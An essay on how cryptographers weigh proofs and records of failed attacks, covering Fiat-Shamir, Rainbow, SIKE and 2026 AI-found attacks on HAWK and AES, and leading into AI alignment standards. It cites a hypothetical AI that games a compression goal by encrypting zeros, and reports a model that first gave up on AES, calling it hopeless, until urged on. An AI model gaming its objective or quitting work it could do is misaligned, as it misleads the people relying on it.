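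Shai Halevi called the method a useful "engineering tool" and preferred standards built on schemes with such proofs to standards built on schemes without them. He rejected pure luck as the reason the schemes had held up so well in practice and suggested two other explanations. Some of the schemes might be insecure, but the attacks are hard to find because the proofs exclude the easier ones. Halevi noted that this explanation becomes less likely the longer the schemes survive. Alternatively, the schemes might share some as yet unidentified feature that makes the method work for them.

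In *The random oracle model*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) defend the method after two decades of use. They regard the counterexamples as artificial and argue that needing a random oracle to prove a protocol secure is not evidence that the protocol is weak in practice. They also describe several protocols whose designers, in avoiding random oracles, introduced weaknesses absent from the original versions.

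Accepting random oracles can also give designers safer options. Many signature schemes need a new random number for each signature, and a faulty random number generator can expose the secret key. Designers can reduce this risk by hashing the key and the message to produce the number. Koblitz and Menezes discuss a variant of ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, that may be more secure in practice than the standard version. The variant, which they call ECDSA+, has security proofs in the random oracle model and a related idealized model, but no known proof outside these models.

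These examples give good reason not to follow Goldreich's advice too strictly. Engineers have to choose among the schemes available, and one whose proof needs no random oracle can still be the worse choice. The claim that the method shows no sign of trouble in practice was easier to undermine, because the failure of a single natural scheme would count against it.

### Proofs of false statements

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a technique that relies heavily on hash functions. It applies to proofs in which a verifier checks a long computation at random places. Quanta Magazine compares the verifier to a professor who grades only 10 of a student's 100 homework problems. The student locks all the answers in boxes before the professor chooses 10 to open. A student with half the answers wrong would pass about once in 1,700 attempts.

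This convinces the professor, but other people might suspect that the professor and the student are working together. The Fiat-Shamir transformation replaces the professor with a hash function. The student publishes a hash of each answer, so the answers can't be changed afterwards, and then hashes this list to determine which boxes to open. Anyone can repeat the calculation later.

A dishonest student can keep changing an answer until the hash selects convenient boxes, so real systems must make each attempt far less likely to succeed. In an example from the cryptographer Matthew Green's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, only one of 2^256 possible challenges lets a cheater through, so someone who tries 2^50 times succeeds with probability 2^-206.

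David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat-Shamir transformation is secure in the random oracle model. A few years later, Goldwasser and Kalai showed in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* that the transformation turns some secure identification schemes into insecure signature schemes, whatever hash function the designer uses. But researchers had built these schemes to fail. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

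In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a more natural target, a Fiat-Shamir proof system based on the GKR protocol. Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed GKR, which lets someone prove that a program gives a certain output on a secret input. Blockchains use similar Fiat-Shamir proofs to check computations by outside computers, so a false proof could make a blockchain accept a payment that never took place. The company Polyhedra offered a version of the attacked system under the name Expander.

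Proofs of this kind leave a tiny chance that a false claim will pass, because some challenges may not expose it. In the interactive version, the verifier keeps that chance tiny by choosing the challenge at random after the prover has committed to everything else. In the Fiat-Shamir version, the challenge is a hash of the program, its public input, its claimed output and the commitment to its secret input. If an attacker computes the challenge and then changes the program to suit it, the challenge changes too.

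The attacker can avoid this by writing a program that computes its own challenge. Green explains the idea with an invented proof system in which a false claim passes whenever the program's true output equals the challenge. His attacker wants to prove that a program outputs BANANAS, although it never does. The program contains a copy of the hash function, and its inputs include the claimed output and a hash of the program's own code. The attacker supplies that hash as an input because inserting it into the code would change the code. The program computes the challenge from these inputs and outputs it, so the true output equals the challenge and the false claim passes.

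The attack on GKR is more elaborate, and it works with any hash function. The malicious program computes the challenges it will face and arranges its internal steps so that the places the verifier checks look correct. Khovratovich and his coauthors also showed how to hide such a program inside a useful one. In the homework analogy, a modified grading program would give every student the same grade as the original, but a cheat could still "prove" that the program had accepted a set of wrong answers.

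Nobody designed GKR to fail, so it is a much more natural example than those from 1998. The attacker still has to get people to accept a program that contains the malicious part, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Quanta Magazine that users would probably choose more efficient programs. In the short term, he worries more about bugs in implementations of the transformation. Green mentions one class of these bugs, where the programmer leaves part of the statement out of the hash. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks.

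Canetti thinks the attack is probably serious. Programmers often modify code for different operating systems, and complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might insert the malicious part unnoticed. Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University believes attackers could easily use the method to steal money. All of them accept the mathematics, but whether the attack is practical depends mostly on how carefully people inspect the programs they rely on.

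Khovratovich and his coauthors warned Polyhedra before they published, and the company quickly released a patch based on a change they had suggested. A month later, Gal Arnon and Yogev proposed another repair. Both repairs require the hash function to be more complex than any program the system checks, so that no such program can compute its own challenge. This restriction resembles the limit on input length that the 1998 paper had left open, and some applications may not be able to accept it. Arnon and Yogev proved their version secure in a new idealized model that allows the known attacks on the ordinary transformation. Their proof is a better test than one in the random oracle model, but it doesn't cover attacks that the new model leaves out. Ron Rothblum warned that other attacks may exist even after one is stopped.

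*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) describes another attack, on proof systems that convert a program into a large set of equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. If the first challenge depends on the program but not on the equations, an attacker can prepare a proof that will pass and then have the program generate equations to fit it. The attack works on variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora. Hashing the equations themselves prevents it. Fenzi proved that a system with this change is as sound as the same system applied to equations that did not come from a program. The proof does not show that the underlying system is secure with a real hash function.

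These attacks weaken the defense that Koblitz and Menezes gave in 2015. At least one deployed proof system was proven secure in the random oracle model but failed with every hash function. Halevi suggested that some attacks were merely hard to find, and he was right in this case.

The attacks also hint at the feature he thought might protect other schemes. In the attacks on GKR, Spartan and Aurora, the attacker controls a program that the proof system handles as part of its input. RSA signers hash their messages but never run them as programs, so none of these attacks threatens RSA signatures.

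### What a proof in the model rules out

A proof in the random oracle model rules out attacks that use the hash function only by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. For example, a forger can multiply two RSA signatures to get a valid signature for any message whose hash is the product of the two original hashes, mod N. But the forger still has to find such a message, and the proof shows that if the RSA assumption holds, neither this attack nor any other that treats the hash function as a black box will succeed.

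The proof does not cover attacks like those on GKR, in which the attacker puts the hash function's code inside a program. Switching to another hash function does not stop these attacks, so the designers have to change the scheme.

A proof in the random oracle model also doesn't cover weaknesses in a particular hash function. In 1998, Canetti and colleagues named MD5 as a typical replacement for a random oracle. Since 2004, researchers have been able to find pairs of messages with the same MD5 hash. An attacker can ask someone to sign the harmless message in such a pair and then attach the signature to the other one. Users can respond by switching to a better hash function, but the proof for RSA signatures is identical for MD5 and SHA-256, so it doesn't help them choose between the two.

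## Public cryptanalysis as evidence

The record of attacks on MD5 and SHA-256 gives users a good reason to choose SHA-256, although it doesn't prove that SHA-256 is secure. Cryptographers rely on similar records when they assume that AES is secure or that factoring is hard. A long record of failed attacks can be much stronger evidence than a single failure, which shows little because the attacker may have lacked a good idea. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried and what they had to work with.

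### Why cryptographers publish their designs

In 1883 the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should be secure "even if everything about the system, except the key, is public knowledge" (as translated in Educative's *Some Key Principles*). Shannon later made the same assumption. Users can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked design means changing every device that runs it.

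Kerckhoffs's principle also makes outside evidence possible. If a designer keeps a cipher secret, few people can attack it, so the lack of known attacks is little evidence that it is secure. According to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, designers have often kept their algorithms secret anyway, and other people then reverse-engineered and broke them. The best practice now is to publish the full details for review before anyone uses the system.

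Designers can't replace this review with their own analysis. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier repeats a remark he first made in the 1990s, that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". It is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way he knows to show that someone has done so is to have the best cryptographers analyze the algorithm for years. Charles Babbage had already written in 1864 that everyone with even a slight knowledge of deciphering was convinced they could construct an unbreakable cipher.

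Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher as a student in the early 1970s that he thought would defeat frequency analysis and even government intelligence agencies. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* quotes his account.

Arbital applies Schneier's remark to proposals for safe AI, because people may be reluctant to search hard for flaws in their own ideas. As an example, it cites the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would do science and create art. Such an AI could achieve this goal far better by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted data would look random until the key was revealed, and could then be compressed to almost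 nothing.

### How much survival is worth

Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, offers a simple model for estimating how likely a design is to be weak after it has survived public review. Suppose a fraction w of new designs are weak, and reviewers find the flaw in a weak design with probability d. Then the fraction of surviving designs that are weak is

w(1 − d) / (1 − wd).

If a third of new designs are weak and reviewers catch 90% of those, only about 5% of the survivors are weak. If reviewers catch just 10%, the figure is 31%, barely below the original third. So a record of failed attacks is strong evidence only if reviewers would probably have broken a weak design.

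Nobody can observe d directly, because some weak designs may not have been broken yet. Bernstein gives a hypothetical example in which researchers break 100 of 1,000 designs within three years and another 10 over the following twelve years. A design picked at random from those that survived the first three years would then have at least a 1.1% chance of being weak. He notes that cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance that a user picks a weak key, but don't obviously worry about this much larger risk.

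### The AES and post-quantum competitions

NIST chose AES through an open competition. It accepted 15 designs in 1998, reduced them to five finalists in 1999 and announced the winner, Rijndael, in 2000. By Bernstein's count, researchers publicly broke five of the 15 within twelve months.

Attackers who can't break a whole cipher can still learn something by attacking a weakened version. With a 128-bit key, Rijndael scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds, and an attacker can try to break a version with fewer. Bernstein concluded from the attacks known in 2024 that Rijndael needs eight rounds to reach 128 bits of security, while Serpent, the runner-up in the AES competition, needs 12 of its 32. Such results give users some idea of how close the best attacks are to breaking the full cipher, and users can see when later attacks get closer.

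The competition left some gaps in the evidence. The public had nine months to comment on the finalists, and NIST chose Rijndael five months later. A group of European experts considered the effort spent on the finalists "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES, the previous standard. Rijndael's designers and NIST claimed that the cipher was not vulnerable to attackers who measure how long encryption takes. Researchers later disproved this with attacks that work however many rounds the cipher has.

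NIST posted 69 designs for its post-quantum competition in 2017, then cut the field to 26 in 2019, partly by merging entries, and to 15 in 2020. In 2022 it selected four for standardization and kept four others under consideration. Designers had to supply software as well as a specification, so anyone could test an attack on a real implementation.

Attackers quickly broke many entries. They recovered a secret from Edon-K in less than a minute and forged WalnutDSA signatures in under a second. NIST did not advance the broken versions, although some teams repaired their designs. For example, Picnic's designers replaced their signature scheme with a version that avoided the known attack.

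In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted the breaks up to November 2023. He called an entry broken if its smallest proposed version was known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. By this standard, researchers broke 21 of the 69 entries during the first round, which lasted about a year, and 12 of the remaining 48 later. Some of the other 36 entries may also be breakable, so the first round found at most 64% of the weak entries (21 of 33), and at least a quarter of the 48 entries left unbroken after it were weak.

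NIST's choices for the second round did not lower the share of submissions that were later broken. It kept 28 of the 48 survivors, and researchers later broke 10 of those 28, compared with two of the 20 it dropped. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than 1% of the time. But his calculation treats the breaks as independent, and four of the 10 broken submissions were related designs that were broken together.

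Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favored fast designs that were less secure. The designs it kept may instead have attracted more attacks, and some dropped entries may have survived only because few people examined them. He points out that several dropped entries closely resembled ones NIST kept, so attention cannot easily explain every difference.

### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005, and Beullens broke it about 17 years later, in the last stage of the competition. Rainbow adds a second layer to an older scheme, Oil and Vinegar, which has withstood attacks since 1999 with suitable parameters.

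Researchers found several attacks on Rainbow and its predecessors in the early 2000s, but little changed after 2008 until the NIST competition renewed interest. New results in the second round led the designers to increase the parameters slightly. In *Improved Cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow*, Beullens (2020) then further reduced the computation needed for an attack and concluded that the new parameters did not meet NIST's requirements, though the designers disagreed.

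Beullens presents the decisive attack in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. In the version he attacked, the public key P consists of 64 quadratic polynomials in 96 variables, with values from a number system of 16 elements. Forging a signature means finding inputs that give 64 required outputs, which is hard for polynomials without special structure. But the signer's secret includes a 32-dimensional space of inputs, O, on which all 64 polynomials are zero.

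Beullens's attack looks for a vector in O:

1. The attacker picks a random input x and forms the function D(y) = P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y). This function is linear in y. For instance, the polynomial y₁y₂ gives x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, and the attacker knows x₁ and x₂.
2. Rainbow's second layer ensures that D maps O into another 32-dimensional space. On O, it therefore acts like a random 32-by-32 matrix, and about one time in 15 such a matrix sends some nonzero vector to zero.
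3. The attacker assumes that this has happened and looks for a vector that makes both D and P zero. The 64 linear equations from D eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, so the quadratic equations become much easier to solve.
4. If there is no solution, the attacker starts again with another x.

Each attempt took about three and a half hours on a laptop, and a full attack needed about 15 attempts, or 53 hours, on average. One vector in O is enough to remove the second layer, and the Oil and Vinegar scheme underneath is too small to resist known attacks. Beullens estimated that the attack takes 2^61 elementary operations, compared with 2^123 for the best previous attack. The laptop attack was on the second-round parameters, and he estimated that the third-round version would take 2^8 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop.

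### SIKE

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, was broken with less warning. It relied on a method called SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. Google and Cloudflare had used SIKE in a large experiment, and its supporters had advertised it as "a decade unscathed". On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round of the competition. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released their attack later that month.

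In *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread on NIST's public mailing list, the user Doge Protocol (2022) reported the attack and its first timings. It recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in 62 minutes on one processor core, and for the largest in under 21 hours. Jao replied within 15 minutes that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive". He mentioned a change that might stop the attack, but warned that attacks only get better. Less than two weeks later, another paper claimed to break the changed version too. Faster programs eventually recovered a key for the largest version in 11 seconds.

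In SIDH, each party starts from a public elliptic curve and takes a secret path through a network of related curves. Each publishes the curve at the end of their path, along with the images of certain points under the map that the path defines. The other party needs these images to compute the shared key. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, writes that these extra points had "always been a concern". Earlier attacks on SIDH had worked only with unusual parameters or against a user who reused a key, and SIKE had a defense against the key-reuse attacks.

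Castryck and Decru used the points to check guesses about part of a path. A 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani links paths between curves to maps between surfaces. If the attacker guesses the next step correctly, a calculation with the published points ends at a surface that splits into two curves, which almost never happens after a wrong guess. So the attacker can find the secret one or two digits at a time, much as Shannon's codebreaker tests a guess about one letter without knowing the rest of the key. A secret of 100 base-3 digits has about 5 × 10^47 possible values, but Sutherland estimated that the attack would need only around 225 tests.

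*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) notes that its method doesn't apply to schemes that use paths between curves but don't publish the points that SIDH does. The theorem the attack needed was 14 years old when SIDH appeared, and nobody publicly connected the two for the next 11 years. A second team then found a similar attack independently, although its paper, *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, mentions that one team member had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project.

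### When silence is informative

These cases suggest five conditions under which a lack of successful attacks is good evidence:

1. People agree in advance on what counts as a break. NIST required an attack to cost at least as much as a key search on AES-128, which it estimated at 2^143 elementary operations. This still left room for dispute. The designers of Kyber, one of the winners, estimated the cost of attacking its smallest version at between 2^135 and 2^165.
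2. Anyone can attack the target. Castryck and Decru needed only the public specification and an ordinary computer, and other people could run their program to confirm the result.
3. Skilled people have reasons to try. Beullens's paper won an award for early-career researchers, according to IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop*, and Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE. But there are few expert cryptanalysts, and a competition with many entries spreads their time thinly.
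4. Partial breaks give warning. Rainbow's security estimates fell several times before the final attack, so a cautious user had reason to avoid it. Researchers had also voiced concern about the extra points in SIKE, but the attacks they published before 2022 worked only in special cases.
5. People who succeed publish their results. Malware called Flame used MD5 collisions to attack computers from 2010 or earlier, and its authors had a method unknown to the public. The researchers who analyzed it thought this method might be older than the published one.

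SIKE met most of these conditions, yet researchers took 11 years to break it. The conditions make people more likely to find a flaw, but someone still has to think of the right idea, and that may take a small research community a long time.

Age and wide use are much weaker evidence than a record of attempted attacks. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes an imaginary engineer whose first three bridges collapse after a day, three days and two weeks. The fourth has stood for a month and survived two rainstorms, but nobody should trust it yet. Likewise, a cipher can stay in use for years because no capable person has analyzed it. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) describes an attack on a smart-grid protocol whose designers had invented their own method for detecting altered messages. The attack broke that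 method with four queries and about 2^25 simple operations, which a computer can do in about a second. Because the encryption key came from the same source, the attacker could read messages as well as forge them.

A long list of passed tests can mislead in a similar way. Testers usually choose their tests before they know where a design is weak, while a cryptanalyst studies the design and builds an attack to suit it. Zimmermann expected the cipher he designed as a student to pass a test for uneven letter frequencies, but a reader of a cryptography textbook could still break it. Testers could have run SIKE millions of times with random keys without noticing its flaw, because the two parties would still have arrived at the same shared key.

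## What a record of failed attacks is worth against a stronger attacker

SIKE went unbroken for 11 years because the small group of specialists who studied it did not think of the right attack. A record of failed attacks is evidence that attackers about as able as those who tried will also fail. It is much weaker evidence that a far more able attacker will fail, and in 2026 AI models began to find attacks that specialists had missed.

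### Shallow flaws and deep flaws

Suppose a new scheme has a shallow flaw with probability 0.3, a deep flaw with probability 0.2 and no flaw with probability 0.5. Years of public attacks would find a shallow flaw with probability 0.9. They would find a deep flaw, which takes a much rarer idea, with probability 0.05. The probability that nobody finds anything is then

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 = 0.72.

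If that happens, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.03/0.72, or about 0.04, for a shallow flaw and 0.19/0.72, or about 0.26, for a deep one. A deep flaw is now more likely than it was at the start, because the failed attacks nearly ruled out a shallow flaw but were only weak evidence against a deep one. If the same people spend the same number of years looking again and still find nothing, the probability of a deep flaw stays at about 0.26.

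Now a stronger attacker arrives, who finds every shallow flaw and 80% of deep ones. This attacker breaks the scheme with probability 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.26, or about 0.25. Another round of attacks by the original group would have succeeded with probability of only about 0.05. But if the stronger attacker fails too, users learn a great deal:

| | At the start | After years of failed attacks | After the stronger attacker also fails |
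|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow flaw | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Deep flaw | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| No flaw | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any scheme. The depth of a flaw also depends on who is looking for it, since one group may need a rare insight to find a flaw that another would find by routine work.

### DES and Shor's algorithm

Cryptographers had met stronger attackers before. IBM designed the cipher DES in the 1970s, and the US government made it a standard in 1977. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences between the ciphertexts that occur more often than they would by chance. These patterns reveal information about the key.

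The method defeated several ciphers of the time, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the method by 1974, had built DES to withstand it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. So for about 16 years, a cipher could have a clean public record and still be vulnerable to an attack the NSA knew about.

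The other case involved a new kind of machine, the quantum computer. RSA had survived 17 years of attempts to factor large numbers when Peter Shor published a quantum factoring algorithm in 1994. His algorithm works by finding a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7, which leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15 and then repeat. The cycle has length 4, and 7 raised to half that length, 7^2, leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. In general these neighbors only share a factor with the original number, but that is enough, because computers find common factors quickly.

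For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is too long for an ordinary computer to find by any known method, but a quantum computer could find its length in polynomial time. As Koblitz and Menezes (2015) note, quantum computers can also solve the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography in polynomial time. Earlier failed attempts to factor large numbers all used ordinary computers, so they gave no reason to expect a quantum computer to fail. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to threaten RSA, so users have had decades to prepare.

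### HAWK

NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, was still in contention. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK found by the language model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and check the attack. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, which HAWK relies on.

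HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a simple lattice, and the secret key removes the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if it could be found efficiently, but they left open whether it could. One of the model's agents looked into the idea and rejected it as infeasible, but another made it work.

The symmetry lets an attacker reduce the original problem to a smaller one. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that anyone who can find the shortest vectors in lattices of dimension n/2 + 1 can recover a HAWK-n key. For HAWK-512 this dimension is 257, and the best known methods for finding shortest vectors take time that grows exponentially with the dimension.

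The estimated number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported that a 96-core server recovered a key in three hours and 42 minutes. The attack remained impractical for the full-size versions. Aumasson now puts the security of HAWK-512 at 108 bits at most and perhaps as low as 81, against a target of 128. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

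According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the result about five hours after it appeared on NIST's public mailing list, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 12 hours later. The designers had already had time to consider the attack, since Anthropic had sent it to them in June.

Two years of review had made HAWK look safer than it was. But the review was still under way, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

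### AES and other ciphers

The same model also improved an attack on AES, which has had far more scrutiny than HAWK. The attack works on seven of the 10 rounds of AES-128. It uses a known technique, storing a large table of intermediate results and looking for matches to reduce the running time. One step of the previous best attack tried 256 possible values and did a table lookup for each. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further speedups the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

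The attack is still far from practical because it needs the encryptions of 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) chosen messages under one key. It also reaches no more rounds than earlier attacks, so the full cipher keeps its margin of three rounds.

Anthropic also found practical attacks on weakened ciphers. LEA, a standard cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds. It improved attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash function SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten.

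The AES work also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of security when the attacker has hardly tried, as in the model's first runs. Those runs found nothing, and the model wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" because AES was the most-studied block cipher in existence. A researcher then told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and don't try. Over the following days, the researcher sent a few more prompts urging it to look for hard and original results, and the model found the new attack.

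Claims that an attack succeeds also need careful checking. The model took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it, since nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 messages. They could check the HAWK and LEA attacks simply by recovering keys.

### Results that matter only for enormous inputs

The algorithm OpenAI used to refute the exponential-time hypothesis in October is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it only tries every possibility in turn unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Szeider also confirmed that the statement OpenAI verified with the proof checker Lean expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

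The next result concerned cryptography directly. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that unreleased Claude models had discovered for problems on structured lattices, including some versions of ring-LWE. NIST's main quantum-resistant standards, ML-KEM for sharing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, also rely on structured lattices, which allow smaller keys.

Anthropic had sent its drafts on 16 November to outside cryptographers, who were members of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) describes the group as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If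 the time needed for an attack grows much more slowly with lattice size than designers assumed, larger lattices add less security than the designers expected.

At the sizes in use, the new attack is much slower than attacks that were already impractical. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The speedup also applies as the degree n of each structured component increases, but the standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security.

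This margin might not last, as a rough calculation shows. For a fixed number of components, the running time has the form n^(c log n), where c is a constant. With n = 256 and logarithms to base 2, this is 2^(64c), so a running time above 2^1000 means c is at least about 15. Reducing c to 2 would cut the running time to about 2^128. CIRG predicts that the attack will improve in the near future but leaves open whether improvements will ever affect practical systems.

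Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, similarly says that the attack is no imminent danger but that constants "very often are improved". In 2022 he had asked colleagues why they chose structured lattices, which gave a clever algorithm more to exploit, instead of accepting larger keys: "why dance on the ledge?" He never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

### The undisclosed findings

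The most serious results of 2026 may be ones that only a small group has seen. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US government bodies also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's guidance did not say that anyone had broken or weakened a particular algorithm, and it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded.

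*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several outsiders' attempts to work out what had happened. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, that the attack runs on ordinary computers, and that RSA might be fine for now. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. No official source has confirmed either account. If Valsorda is right, public researchers missed the weakness for about four decades.

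*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that they had found weaknesses, but said these had always existed, were unrelated to the lattice papers and were not an immediate threat. The experts may still have been right that nobody had cracked modern encryption, but their lack of evidence meant little while the companies were keeping their findings private.

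The companies have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies themselves appear to take them seriously, since both had planned to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

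### Which schemes held

One reading of these events is that long records of failed attacks were worth little. Specialists had not refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in 27 years or found HAWK's weakness in two, and AI models did both within a few months. A more hopeful reading is that the attacks that would matter in practice have mostly not appeared. Nobody has publicly broken a widely deployed scheme with AI, and capable models have now tried to break some of these schemes and failed. The December findings make the hopeful reading weaker than it was in the summer, because the lack of a public break no longer means that nobody has found a weakness.

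The results differ by type of scheme, but both readings treat cryptography as a single thing. The published attacks that did the most damage to a scheme's foundations exploited mathematical structure, such as the symmetry in HAWK. Anthropic, a stronger attacker in terms of the worked example, tried and failed to find a better attack, quantum or classical, on lattices without extra structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind these lattices. CIRG calls this "meaningful evidence" for the security of mainstream schemes of this type.

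Aumasson argues that ciphers such as AES and hash functions such as SHA-3 should hold up for a related reason. Their designers deliberately remove any pattern that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, is a long series of exclusive-ors, additions and bit rotations, and mixing exclusive-ors with additions prevents a simple description in terms of either operation. Aumasson thinks the most significant part of the AES result may be that the model found no stronger attack.

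He also argues that nearly all attacks on such ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored so thoroughly that a new class of attack is unlikely. This argument is less convincing, because the failure to find a new class is itself a record of human attackers' failures, and the public record contained no differential cryptanalysis before 1990. His broader prediction in July, that language models would not break any established scheme, also looks less safe after December, although weaknesses in public-key schemes would not count against his argument about AES.

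Designers need structure to write reductions, so avoiding it means giving up that kind of proof. Aumasson gives the example of VSH, a hash function built from RSA-like operations. Its designers could prove that finding two inputs with the same output is hard, but the same structure let attackers work backward from an output to an input. A designer may therefore have to choose between a scheme with a proof and one with less structure for a clever attacker to exploit.

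### What the labs would need to report

A failed AI attack is more reassuring the harder the AI tried. In the worked example, the stronger attacker's failure reduced the probability of a deep flaw from 0.26 to 0.07. If that attacker would have found only 10% of deep flaws, the probability would have fallen only to 0.25. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth from an announcement that says only that a model found no attack.

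CIRG therefore urged AI labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptographers have seldom kept such records. Aumasson notes that they have spent thousands of hours attacking established ciphers, and that most of this work produced nothing and so went unpublished. AI labs could easily do better, because their systems can log every attempt. Anthropic's account of the AES work comes close to what CIRG wants, since it gives the cost, the prompts, the amount of text the model produced and the model's reasoning at the decisive step.

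Secrecy makes a record of failed attacks weaker evidence of security. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This may slow criminals, but it also leaves outside researchers with weaker tools for testing the same schemes. If the labs did pause their own work, users can't infer from the absence of new attacks after the pause whether their encryption is sound.

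## The argument for a mixed standard, and what alignment would have to define

Even after the discoveries of 2026, cryptographers accept schemes without an unconditional proof of security. They rely on a mixed standard that combines definitions, conditional proofs, idealized models and failed attacks as evidence.

The argument for judging AI systems by a mixed standard has four premises:

1. Society is right to rely on cryptography without unconditional proof.
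2. The mixture of definition, reduction, idealized model and attack record is what justifies this reliance.
3. Alignment researchers can supply a counterpart to each part of the mixture.
4. The remaining differences between ciphers and AI systems do not undo the support that these counterparts give.

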